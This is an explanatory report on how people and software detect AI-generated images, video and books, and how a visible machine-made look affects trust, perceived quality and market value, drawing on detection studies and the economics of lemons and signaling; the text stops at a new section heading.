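# Visible AI authorship as a mark of low quality, and how detectability shapes the market value of generated media

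## Origin, appearance and disclosure

Generative AI models turn a written request into a picture, a video clip, a song, a book or a 3D model, and each additional item costs almost nothing to produce. Their output now appears alongside human work in stock-image libraries, advertisements, bookshops and social media feeds. Many people like a work less, or pay less for it, once they believe a machine made it. They often base this belief on how the work looks, and they are sometimes wrong. The market value of a picture or film therefore depends on three things that people often conflate: who made it, whether it looks machine-made, and what the audience is told about how it was made.

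### Three questions about one picture

Suppose an online shop offers a print of a harbour at dusk for $40. A shopper could ask three yes-or-no questions about it. Did a generative model make the picture? Does it look as though one did? Has anyone told the shopper that a model made it? The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to either of the others, so there are eight possible combinations of answers.

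| Did AI make it? | Does it look AI-made? | Is the viewer told that AI made it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Boats melt into the quay; the caption reads "AI-generated" |
| Yes | Yes | No | The same melting boats, no caption |
| Yes | No | Yes | A flawless AI harbour with an "AI-generated" caption |
| Yes | No | No | The flawless AI harbour without a caption, which passes as human work |
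| No | Yes | Yes | A painter's glossy harbour under a mistaken AI tag |
| No | Yes | No | The same glossy painting, untagged, which shoppers suspect |
| No | No | Yes | A visibly hand-painted harbour under a mistaken AI tag |
| No | No | No | The hand-painted harbour, taken for what it is |

A work is AI-generated when a generative model produced most of what the audience sees or hears. It is AI-assisted when a person made it with some help from a model, such as removing a lamppost from a photograph. People disagree about where the line falls. In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) suggest asking whether a person's judgment, attention or authorship is part of what the buyer is paying for. By that test, a generated face in a commissioned portrait matters a great deal and the removed lamppost hardly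 at all.

The machine look is the degree to which viewers judge a work to be AI-made from the work alone, whatever its true origin. It depends on the audience as well as the work, so it can change while the work stays the same. A glossy, evenly lit digital painting from 2015 raised no suspicion of AI when it was new, but it may well do so today. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found one reviewer in 2024 accusing a 2018 title of being AI-generated, and another in 2025 complaining that a 2019 title read like ChatGPT output. Two reviews are a small sample, but both books came out before ChatGPT existed, so the accusations were clearly false. Such accusations can rarely be ruled out with this much certainty.

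AI work that passes as human is harder to study outside experiments, because people don't complain about AI they haven't noticed. People who say they can always spot an AI picture aren't counting the ones they mistook for human work.

A "no" to the third question may mean that the shopper was told nothing about how the picture was made, or that the shop named a human painter. A researcher who compares an "AI" caption with a "human artist" caption measures the harm from the "AI" caption plus any benefit from the "human artist" caption, and will tend to find a bigger gap than a researcher who compares an "AI" caption with no statement of origin.

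Changing origin, appearance or disclosure one at a time helps to identify the cause of a loss of value. If shoppers offer less for the flawless AI harbour picture with its AI caption than without it, the difference is a disclosure penalty, meaning a fall in ratings, trust or payment when the same work is declared AI-made. If neither AI picture has a caption and shoppers still prefer the clean boats to the melting ones, they are responding to what they see. Part of that response is dislike of the malformed boats, and part may be a quality inference, which is a guess from a visible feature about something hidden, such as whether the seller checked the file at all.

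If the flawless AI harbour is shown beside a human painting that nobody can tell from it, with no information about the origin of either, buyers have no difference to react to. Origin can affect a sale only through something the buyer sees or learns, though it may matter afterwards if a hidden fault emerges or somebody exposes the seller. Once buyers know which is which, some will pay more for the painting simply because a person made it, which is a taste for human origin. The human-made premium is the whole amount by which the price of human-made work exceeds that of comparable AI work, from this taste and all other causes combined.

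### How authorship comes to light

Detectability is how reliably anyone can establish a work's true origin. Viewers try to do this in several ways, most commonly by inspecting the work itself. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) gathered 516 Reddit posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop". The Reddit users pointed to merged bodies, misaligned faces and a sign reading "expror" instead of "exit". The book reviewers in Dibia's sample cited em dashes, repetitive sentences and, in one colouring book, a small figure with leaves growing out of its head. Some also searched for the author and found no such person. Better generators will eliminate visible errors such as misspelled signs, but a missing author will remain a clue because it lies outside the work.

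A label is a more direct sign of AI authorship, but its absence is weak evidence that a person made the work. Li and Banks note that TikTok, YouTube and Meta require disclosure only when content looks realistic enough to deceive. YouTube exempts clearly unrealistic material, such as someone riding a unicorn through a fantastical world. The rules therefore target AI work that doesn't look machine-made and leave much of the obvious material unlabelled. Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated content, but when Dibia wrote in 2026, it did not show their declarations to shoppers.

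Detection software estimates from the file itself whether a model produced it. Software and viewers both miss some AI works and wrongly flag some human ones. The hit rate is the share of AI works correctly called AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human works wrongly called AI. Both rates can vary for the same detector. Dibia cites work on literary prose in which leading detectors flagged 97% of text from a directly prompted model but 3% of text from a model fine-tuned on an author's books.

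Finally, a third party may expose the work, such as a reviewer, a journalist or a rival who recognises the style. Unlike a label, exposure usually comes after the seller has chosen to keep quiet, so the audience learns about the AI use and the seller's silence at the same time, and a loss of trust may be a response to either. People can also make accusations without proof. Of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify by the evidence behind them, seven came with none. But when several readers independently point to a phantom author or to generated illustrations, as happened with two gardening titles, the accusation deserves more weight than one reader's hunch about style.

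### Slop

The usual insult for AI work is "slop". According to Fortune's *The word of the year is slop, Merriam-Webster says* (2025), the word meant soft mud in the 1700s and later anything of little value. Li and Banks trace it further back, to around 1400 and Old English words for dung and slime. In the 2010s, users of anonymous forums such as 4chan applied it to human-made films and other culture that they thought lazy and interchangeable. People began using it for AI pictures only after the first popular image generators appeared in 2022.

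Dictionaries do not fully agree on what "slop" now means. Merriam-Webster defines it as low-quality content made with AI, usually in large quantities. Cambridge defines it as content of very low quality, typically made with AI. The American Dialect Society's *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* also records a wider use, for anything of little value produced in bulk. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) doubt that a strict definition is possible and instead offer three typical features: slop has a superficial competence with little substance beneath it, takes far less effort than the same thing would without AI, and can be mass-produced. They also object to the negative judgment built into the word, pointing out that the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Norman Rockwell's pictures as kitsch in 1939 and that Rockwell now has his own museum.

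Ordinary users are looser still. Most of the complaints that Li and Banks sorted were about the content, including 108 about visual faults, but 35 objected to machine origin itself. One person responded to an AI picture with a kind message about accepting trans children by asking where to find somebody to redraw it by hand. That viewer objected to how the picture was made. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* that human writing can also read as slop.

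Someone who calls a work "slop" may therefore be making a claim about its origin, the effort behind it, its quality, or all three. A count of how often people use the word is a fair measure of their annoyance but a poor measure of how much AI work there is or how bad it is.

### What counts as a loss of value

Studies of the penalty for AI work measure quite different things. Liking is a rating of the work itself. Trust concerns whether the viewer believes the picture, or the person or company behind it. The click-through rate is the number of clicks on an advertisement divided by the number of times it was shown. Researchers measure willingness to pay, the most a person would give for a good, by asking a hypothetical question or by taking bids with real money. Sales are the purchases recorded in a market. The maker's reputation outlasts any single work and affects the price of the next one.

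These measures need not move together. Viewers click before they have looked properly and give ratings afterwards. People can easily say they would never pay for AI art, whereas bidders using real money have to decide whether a work is worth the price. Sales also depend on price, advertising and what else is in the shop, so a cheap AI print may outsell a painting that every buyer likes better. Reviewers are a small and unusually motivated share of buyers.

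*The ChatGPT Millionaire*, a self-published guide, illustrates the last point. It was the most heavily accused book in Dibia's sample: nine of its 18 most helpful critical reviews alleged AI authorship. It also ranked second on its bestseller list, with 4,603 reviews averaging 4.1 stars. Books in the sample that drew such accusations had a median rank of 5.5, compared with 7.0 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But every book in the sample had already reached a bestseller list, which excludes any book that suspicion kept from selling at launch, so the figures cannot show that suspicion is harmless to sales in general.

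Attention is an even weaker guide to esteem, because a view counts the same whatever the viewer thinks of the video. Li and Banks describe an AI-generated video about a ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white one. It has 186.5 million views and is typical of what people call slop. Some of the Reddit users enjoyed such videos, one of them "ironically", and others shared them to complain.

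### When buyers cannot judge quality

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can inspect a search good before paying, as with the colours of a print on a screen, but can judge an experience good, such as a novel, only by using it. The buyer of a credence good may never be able to judge it. Human origin is a credence quality, because someone can own a painting for years without learning whether a person made it. One work can combine all three kinds of quality. A 3D model may look fine in the shop's preview and deform badly when an animator bends its arm, and the buyer may still be unable to tell whether a person built it. McGurk and Khachaturov draw on earlier work by the economists Darby and Karni to argue that formal certification tends to arise where the gap between claimed and checkable quality is wide, the market is large enough to bear the fixed cost, and buyers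 can coordinate. They think markets for human-made work now meet all three conditions, though most of the certifying institutions this predicts do not exist yet.

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof worked out what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example is used cars, the bad ones of which are called "lemons". Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so that every sale could leave both sides better off. Buyers cannot see x. At a price p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2 and is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer. Nobody will knowingly pay p for that. Lowering the price does not help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then stop selling, and in this example trade ends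 altogether. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it destroys as well as the money that cheated buyers lose. In the case of the harbour print, a painter can lose a sale to sellers who pass off AI pictures as paintings, even if no customer ever catches one. The argument applies only if buyers care about the hidden quality, so it does not cover shoppers who want a pleasant harbour and do not mind who painted it. Akerlof also listed remedies that markets already used, including guarantees, brand names and licences.

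Sellers of good work can also try to prove its quality. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed when this succeeds. In his example, an employer cannot tell workers who produce 1 from workers who produce 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive stay away if 2 − y\* is less than 1, and the more productive enrol if 2 − y\*/2 is greater than 1, so any y\* between 1 and 2 sorts the two groups correctly, even though education in this example does not make anyone more productive. Economists call this result separating, because a credible signal lets each type receive a different wage. Without a signal the result is pooling, and the employer pays everyone the average. The sorting depends entirely on the difference in cost,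 because if education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Fine finish in a picture used to work a little like Spence's education, because a trained painter could achieve it in days and an untrained one could hardly achieve it at all. With an image generator, either can now produce it in a minute.

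## How well people can tell AI images and video from human-made ones

Researchers mix AI images or clips with human-made ones, show them one at a time and ask viewers whether each is AI-made. They measure how often viewers mistake AI work for human work and how often they mistake human work for AI. Most recent tests compare AI output with photographs and camera footage, so they apply more directly to stock pictures, advertising and film than to painting.

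### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

For *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues collected 271 real and 2,420 AI clips in which one person speaks to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The AI clips came from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound and called each one real or fake. They could replay each clip up to ten times. They called 52.6% of the AI clips fake (the hit rate) and 24.0% of the real clips fake (the false-alarm rate).

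Somebody who calls every clip fake catches all the AI and accuses all the real footage too, so a hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate beside it. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, turns the two rates into a measure of ability and a measure of leaning. It assumes that every clip gives the viewer some impression of artificiality. These impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for real clips and one, with a higher average, for AI clips. The viewer says "AI" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

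d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area below it. For DF26, z(0.526) is 0.065 and z(0.240) is −0.706, so d′ is about 0.77. A d′ of zero means the viewer cannot tell the two apart. A viewer with no bias toward either answer would be right about 65% of the time with a d′ of 0.77, and about 84% of the time with a d′ of 2.

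Response bias describes where the threshold sits. The usual measure, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z-values. For DF26 it is 0.32, and a positive value means viewers leaned towards "real". If the same viewers became more suspicious but no better at telling the clips apart, so that c fell to zero, they would catch about 65% of the AI clips and mislabel about 35% of the real ones as AI.

Viewers in the study by Shykula and colleagues called 52.6% of AI clips fake, compared with 24% of real clips, so they were clearly noticing something in many of the AI clips. The paper describes the 52.6% hit rate as barely above chance, which understates how well they did. If the AI clips had no visible flaws, viewers would have called them fake as often as real clips, so the benchmark should be 24%, not 50%. The paper itself applies this benchmark to one generator, LTX 2.3. When that model started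 from a frame of real footage, viewers called 25.2% of its clips fake, which is what one would expect if they could see no difference.

The volunteers saw equal numbers of real and fake clips, but a social media feed or stock library may have a different mix. Suppose that one clip in ten is AI and that the two rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 clips, viewers would catch about 53 of the 100 AI clips and mislabel 216 of the 900 real ones as AI. Only about one in five of their 269 "AI" verdicts would be right, compared with 69% if half the clips were AI. With one AI clip in ten, the viewers' overall accuracy would be 74%, which is worse than the 90% they could get by calling every clip real. In practice, people who expect little AI would probably want stronger evidence before calling a clip AI, so they would mislabel fewer real clips but miss more AI ones.

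### What makes a video hard to spot

The DF26 volunteers also judged older kinds of deepfake, in which software swaps or animates a face. They caught 74.5% of the fakes in one collection and 69.8% in another, with false-alarm rates similar to their rate on DF26. Since the same people did all three tasks, this is fairly good evidence that fully generated scenes are harder to spot than altered faces.

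Detection rates vary widely by generator. Viewers identified 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 as AI, but only 47.5% of those from Google's Veo 3.1. Better-liked clips can evidently be easier to identify. Grok Imagine had the highest rating of the seven generators on a public leaderboard of video quality and HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the lowest, yet viewers identified only 42.7% of the clips HunyuanVideo made from text. Each figure is based on roughly 100 to 130 answers and could be off by up to ten points, but the gaps between Grok Imagine and the other two are much wider than that.

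How often people catch AI video also depends on what the generator starts from. Text-to-video generation works from a written description alone, while image-to-video generation animates a still picture. Shykula and colleagues tested three models both ways. Starting from a real frame instead of text lowered the hit rate from 45.4% to 25.2% for LTX 2.3 and from 52.1% to 33.6% for Wan 2.2, but changed it little for HunyuanVideo.

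Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, had found the reverse. Their 87 viewers caught 79% of image-to-video clips, 43% of text-to-video clips and 49% of "outpainted" clips, in which a model extends real footage beyond its original frame. They also mistook 36% of real clips for AI. But each method used a different 2025 generator and supplied only six clips, which designers had picked as the best of several attempts. The ranking may therefore reflect the generators as much as the methods. Shykula and colleagues' comparison is the better guide because they used the same model throughout. Sarfraz and colleagues also report a general bias towards assuming AI, but their own figures don't seem to support this, since viewers said "AI" for about 46% of the clips when half of them were AI.

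Runway, a company that sells a video generator, tested its own Gen-4.5 model in *The Turing Reel* in January 2026. The study had 1,043 people each judge 20 five-second clips, half of them real. Runway generated each AI clip from the first frame of a real one, in a single attempt. Participants were right 57.1% of the time, identifying 56.1% of the AI clips and 58.0% of the real ones. That is a d′ of about 0.36, less than half the figure for DF26, even though the hit rate was higher. Accuracy was highest for faces, hands and human actions, at 58–65%, and fell to 45–47% for animals and architecture.

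Runway's headline claim was that over 90% of people could not reliably tell AI video from real video, because only 99 participants judged 15 or more of the 20 clips correctly. Twenty clips are too few to support this, since someone who can tell 70% of the time would score below 15 more often than not. The 99 are also weak evidence of a gifted minority, because about 83 people would have reached 15 by luck if every participant had a 57.1% chance on each clip. The 57.1% average is more informative than the headline, though it comes from a company with an interest in its clips looking real.

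Independent results for news-like footage are somewhat better. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), Liang, Ma and colleagues gave nine generation systems the first frames of real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Twenty reviewers sorted the generated clips and the real footage into "real", "generated" and "uncertain". They labelled 60.3% of the AI clips "generated", with large differences between systems.

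| Source of the clip | Called generated | Called real | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 40.7% | 51.9% | 7.4% |
| Kling | 45.1% | 47.7% | 7.3% |
| HappyHorse | 55.9% | 37.2% | 6.9% |
| Runway's generator | 59.7% | 34.8% | 5.6% |
| Hailuo | 63.0% | 31.8% | 5.3% |
| LTX | 64.6% | 30.3% | 5.1% |
| Wan 2.2 Lightning | 66.6% | 28.5% | 4.9% |
| Wan 2.2 dynamic | 67.5% | 27.0% | 5.5% |
| OmniWeaving | 75.8% | 19.5% | 4.7% |
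| Real footage | 22.8% | 71.9% | 5.3% |

Of the roughly 16,000 AI clips, 633 passed as real with five reviewers in a row. These reviewers had far more practice than an ordinary viewer, since at three judgments per clip, each would have judged well over 2,000 clips.

Viewers identify AI video more accurately when the scene gives the generator more chances to make mistakes. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, showed 40 people short clips of physical events, such as a liquid pouring, half of them real and half from Veo 3.1. After watching each clip twice in a laboratory, people were right 78.4% of the time. The equivalent figure for Veo 3.1's clips of talking people in DF26 is about 62%. In one AI clip, juice pours from a dispenser but the level of the liquid stays the same. People mostly watched the stream on the first viewing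 and looked more at the level on the second. The second viewing may well have helped, but its effect on accuracy is unknown because nobody gave a verdict after only one.

Results for ordinary scenes from late-2025 models fell in between. For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues asked 973 US adults in November 2025 to judge whether clips were AI-generated or human-made. The AI clips showed everyday health, environmental and entertainment scenes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, and each was matched with a human-made clip on the same topic. Accuracy was 62.5%, average d′ was 0.66, and there was almost no bias toward either answer. Before starting, participants predicted on average that they would get 62% right, but they overestimated their rank among American adults by about 13 percentile points.

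All of these viewers knew that some clips were AI and were asked to look for them, while people scrolling through a feed mostly aren't checking. On the other hand, several of the tests removed the sound, which can give a clip away. The results apply only to the generators tested.

### Why accuracy on pictures ranges from 54% to 85%

Results vary even more for still pictures. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people played an online game with 120 pictures of men and women and were right 54% of the time. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 adults judged portraits with an average accuracy of 85.2%. Both studies used image generators from 2025, so neither result describes today's pictures, but the gap shows how much a test's design affects its result.

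Selection is probably the largest reason these results differ. Pavão took captions from real web photographs, ran each one through Midjourney v7 several times and kept the most convincing pictures. He acknowledges the bias but argues that people who post AI pictures also choose their best ones. Kim and Kim showed a photograph of a face to ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3, asked the model to write a prompt that would recreate it, and used the resulting picture. A seller who wants to pass AI pictures off as photographs is more likely to pick the most convincing ones, as Pavão did, than to use whatever the model produces, as a careless seller might.

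The task also differed. Kim and Kim's participants saw only close-up portraits, while Pavão's pictures showed whole scenes, such as a man walking through an airport. Kim and Kim's participants also began with four practice pictures and learned the right answer after each. Pavão's players recognised only 56% of the real photographs, as would be expected if they could find no reliable difference between the real and AI pictures and were guessing at both.

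The choice of generator can produce a gap this large even when researchers don't select which generated images to show. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) took 200 real photographs like those people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. They had six generators recreate each photograph from the same description and kept every image. The 136 participants, who had no forensic training, identified 93.0% of the Qwen-Image-Plus images as fake but only 48.5% of those from Gemini 3 Pro Image. They could still distinguish the Gemini images from real photographs slightly, since they called only 35.8% of the real ones fake, although the paper describes the 48.5% rate as indistinguishable from chance. Participants were most suspicious of receipts, and called 51.3% of the real ones fake.

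The next table covers the studies so far that give both rates, with d′ calculated from the overall figures. The portrait rates come from *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of data from almost the same participants.

| Study | Material | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
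| Pavão | Hand-picked pictures of people | 51.8% | 44.2% | 0.19 |
| Runway | Varied video | 56.1% | 42.0% | 0.36 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Selected video, three methods | 57% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Tan and colleagues | Unselected evidence photographs | 65.4% | 35.8% | 0.76 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Video of people speaking | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 |
| Liang and colleagues | Crisis video | 60.3% | 22.8% | 1.01 |
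| Kim and Kim | Unselected portraits | 84.7% | 14.3% | 2.09 |

Accuracy on the portraits also varied by viewer, falling from about 88% among people in their twenties to about 66% among those in their sixties. People on computers scored 3.65 points higher than people on phones, and age mattered less on a computer. The participants chose to play an online game, so the averages for the whole population could differ.

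### The clues people use

Kim and Kim asked participants which clues they had used. The most common answers were a painting-like appearance, texture, and a feeling or intuition. Among phone users of the same age and sex who reported the same other clues, those who looked at texture scored 4.0 points higher, those who looked for a painting-like appearance 2.4 points higher, and those who used intuition 1.9 points higher. The advantage for intuition disappeared once the analysis also allowed for confidence and experience with AI. The effects were small, with the three clues together accounting for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 26% for age and sex. No clue made a reliable difference among the smaller number of computer users. The painting-like look may also be specific to the two generators tested, and could disappear in their next versions.

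Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members debate whether pictures and clips are AI. Of 10,745 comments that gave reasons, 70.5% cited something visible or audible, such as a warped object, an impossible background or a strange hand. Only 3.9% reported tracing the item to its source, for instance with a reverse image search, though finding an original upload from 2015 can nearly settle the question, while a garbled sign only raises suspicion. Commenters who cited typical AI mistakes or named a particular model concluded "real" more often than the rest, which suggests that some of them were correcting other people's false alarms.

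It is unclear whether looking longer helps. In Pavão's game, slower answers were more often right, and correct answers overtook wrong ones only at around 15 seconds. Tan and colleagues found the opposite, with accuracy falling from 72.0% for the fastest fifth of answers to 60.6% for the slowest. Participants in both studies chose how long to look, so they may have spent longer on the pictures they found difficult. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy. In Tan and colleagues' test, accuracy rose from about 30% for answers near the bottom of a seven-point confidence scale to 82% at the top.

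Practice seems to help mainly when people learn the right answers. Tan and colleagues' participants got no better over 20 pictures, and Pavão's repeat players improved only slightly. But in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 192 people before and after a short session of learning from examples, and accuracy rose significantly. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) also reports a gain from training. Each analyst judged half of the pictures before the training and the other half afterwards.

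### Crowds and software

A group can identify AI media more accurately than its members do individually. On r/RealOrAI, some users post items whose origin they already know and challenge others to judge whether they are AI. An automated account summarises the discussion after 12 hours, and the poster then reveals the answer. For 285 such posts, Elmas found that the crowd's overall view was right 72.3% of the time, compared with 66% for individual comments that gave reasons. The crowd identified 95 of 119 AI posts but also called 55 of 166 real ones AI, which gives a d′ of about 1.27. Posters pick items they expect to be tricky, so comparisons with laboratory tests are rough. Only 38 of the posts were digital art. Of these, the crowd identified 11 of the 15 AI works and mistook 5 of the 23 human ones for AI. This sample is very small, but it is closer to the market for illustration than any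 test on photographs.

Adding commenters does not always make the majority more accurate. On the 20 posts with exactly three reasoned comments, the majority was right only 45% of the time, mostly because two suspicious commenters outvoted one who was correct. On the 27 posts with four or more, it was right 85% of the time. A larger crowd is also more likely to include someone who finds the source. The automated summaries mentioned tracing the source in 20.6% of cases, about five times as often as individual comments did. Mentions of visible details were no more common in the summaries than in the comments, although a summary covers a whole thread and would be expected to include more kinds of evidence.

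Vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, now beat people on some of the same material. Kim and colleagues tested 19 of them on the 2025 portraits. In June 2026 the best ones only matched adults in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later a new model, gpt-5.6-sol, scored 92.8%, against 88.5% for people in their twenties. Another, claude-fable-5, identified all 132 AI portraits but also labeled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI.

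If one portrait in ten were AI-generated, about a third of the portraits claude-fable-5 labelled as AI would be AI, even though it identified every AI portrait in the test. For gpt-5.6-sol, which missed some AI portraits but almost never labelled a real one as AI, the figure would be about 86%. That estimate is uncertain because the test contained only 66 real photographs, and a couple more mistakes would lower it considerably. About a quarter of the models' answers also changed at least once over six runs when the researchers changed the labelled examples at the start of the prompt.

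A model that can spot year-old AI portraits may still miss newer AI pictures. Tan and colleagues tested four earlier models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on their evidence photographs. The models never labelled a real photograph as AI, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image, far fewer than people did. Video is also difficult for models. On crisis clips, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy averaged about 61% across real and AI footage, and about 55% on a set built around the 633 clips that had fooled five reviewers.

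Dedicated detectors can work well on the kind of material they were trained on and fail on anything else. Shykula and colleagues scored nine of them by how often each rated a random AI clip as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The nine scored between 75.6% and 94.3% on a collection of older deepfakes, and between 44.0% and 69.7% on DF26. All nine were trained on a much older set of face manipulations. Retraining the best one on clips from a single newer generator raised its score on Veo 3.1 from 76.6% to 95.6%, but retraining it on a different generator's clips made it slightly worse on average. Some detectors did fairly well on the LTX clips that people could not tell from real footage, so they must pick up traces that people do not see.

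Copying and sharing can remove those traces. Li and colleagues passed pictures through several social media platforms, and printed or photographed them again. The best of 17 detectors was right 89.6% of the time overall, but its hit rate fell from 93.5% on original files to 64.3% on the reprinted and rephotographed ones. Another detector's hit rate fell from 89.7% to 1.4%. Liang and colleagues imitated online sharing by recompressing and shrinking clips, lowering the frame rate and adding a news badge. This reduced the share of AI clips caught by detectors adapted from multimodal models from 46.0% to 1.4%. A marketplace that scans the seller's original upload therefore has a much easier job than a customer who checks a copy from social media.

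### Doubt about authentic footage

Watching AI video can also make people doubt real video. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed 100 people either videos identified as AI or human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos. Those who had started with AI reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic and less confidence in their own judgments. Disclosing that the first videos were AI did not prevent this effect. Participants gave these reports shortly after watching, and it is not clear how long the doubt lasts or how often it leads people to misjudge a video.

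Elmas's forum data suggest that people who spend their time looking for AI can become more likely to mistake real posts for it. Over the year he studied, the odds that the crowd would call a real post AI rose by about 16% a month. The crowd seems to have caught more of the AI posts too, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. This is roughly the pattern to expect when viewers become readier to call posts AI without getting better at telling them from real ones.

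## Why a machine-made look is taken as a sign of low quality

Viewers who call a picture AI-made are often wrong about its origin, but they may still be right to trust it less. Someone buying a print online can't tell whether the file is sharp enough for a poster. If such hidden faults are more common among works that look machine-made, the look is useful evidence about quality, whoever made the picture.

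Inferring low quality from a machine-made look depends on three premises, each plausible but not always true. The first is that viewers notice careless AI work more often than careful AI work. The second is that a machine-made look suggests the seller spent little money or effort. The third is that a seller who skimped on what buyers can see may also have skimped on what they can't.

### Careless AI work is easier to notice

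A careful seller makes a dozen versions from one prompt and discards the ones with strange hands, while a careless seller publishes the first. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) shows that this selection matters. It compared 39 AI pictures of people, hand-picked for an online detection test, with 482 more generated from the same prompts and left unfiltered. The hand-picked pictures were harder to identify as AI than 84% of the new ones. Where viewers had identified the hand-picked picture as AI only 30–50% of the time, they identified the new versions 31 percentage points more often. Some of that gap would have appeared without any skill in choosing, because a picture singled out for having fooled most viewers will usually fool more people than new attempts from the same prompt.

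Careful sellers' AI pictures tend to pass as human work, so the ones viewers notice come disproportionately from sellers who didn't check their work. Suppose a market holds 1,000 AI works and 1,000 human works, and half of each are poor, meaning they have a fault buyers discover only after paying. Viewers flag 80% of the poor AI works as AI, because sellers who leave in hidden faults also leave in visible ones. They also flag 20% of the good AI works and 20% of all human works.

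| | Works | Flagged as AI | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor AI | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Good AI | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Poor human | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Good human | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| All works | 2,000 | 700 | 1,300 |
| Share that are poor | 50% | 71% | 38% |

AI and human works are equally good on average in this market, but 71% of the works that look AI-made are poor (500 of 700), compared with 38% of the others (500 of 1,300). Even a buyer with no dislike of AI would therefore do well to avoid anything that looks AI-made, although 200 of the works avoided would be human.

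The same buyer could easily overestimate how much AI work is poor. Viewers recognise 500 AI works as AI, and 400 of those are poor, so anyone who judges AI by these examples will think that four-fifths of it is poor, when the true share is half. The 400 good AI works that pass unnoticed improve the reputation of human artists instead. So a buyer in this market is right to mark down a work that looks AI-made, but has no reason to mark down one that looks fine and turns out to be AI.

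A machine-made look becomes less informative as poor AI work gets harder to spot. If viewers flag only 30% of the poor AI works and the other rates stay the same, 250 of the 450 flagged works are poor (56%), compared with 750 of the 1,550 unflagged works (48%). At 20%, flagged works are no more likely to be poor than unflagged ones, although the total amount of poor work hasn't changed.

Something like this may already be happening with video ads. For *AI Ads Are Good Enough — And That's the Problem*, the research company Ipsos and two Syracuse University academics tested 20 ads on 3,000 Americans, with one human-made and one AI-generated ad for each of ten brands. Google's Gemini inferred a possible brief from each human-made ad and then planned a new ad, which OpenAI's Sora 2 generated. Only 25% of the people who saw an AI ad were at least somewhat confident that it was AI-made. The human-made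 ads still scored 14% higher on a measure of short-term sales impact and 17% higher on a measure of long-term benefit to the brand.

Both scores are Ipsos' predictions from viewers' responses, not actual sales. The human ads also had the advantage of being finished campaigns for major brands. They were made before 2021, according to Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026), so some viewers may have seen them before. Nobody edited the AI ads creatively, although some needed several attempts. The result still suggests that AI work can be weaker in ways that viewers respond to even when they don't recognise its origin.

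Viewers also notice some flaws more readily than others. *Characterizing Photorealism* examined the 218 AI pictures in its test that viewers found harder to identify. Of these, 59% contained objects that could not work properly, such as a lopsided tennis racket with slack strings, and 51% contained errors of anatomy. When viewers explained why they thought a picture was AI, 61% of their comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned such objects. The comparison is rough because the comments also covered easier pictures. Still, for some uses, such as illustrating a tennis manual, a faulty racket would matter more than misshapen fingers.

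In the same study, viewers identified 72% of AI pictures after one second and 82% after 20 seconds. The study set viewing times at random, which gives a clearer answer about the effect of time than studies that let people choose how long to look. Because people look only briefly at pictures in a feed, many flaws that would count against a picture on a shop page will go unnoticed there.

### When dislike comes first

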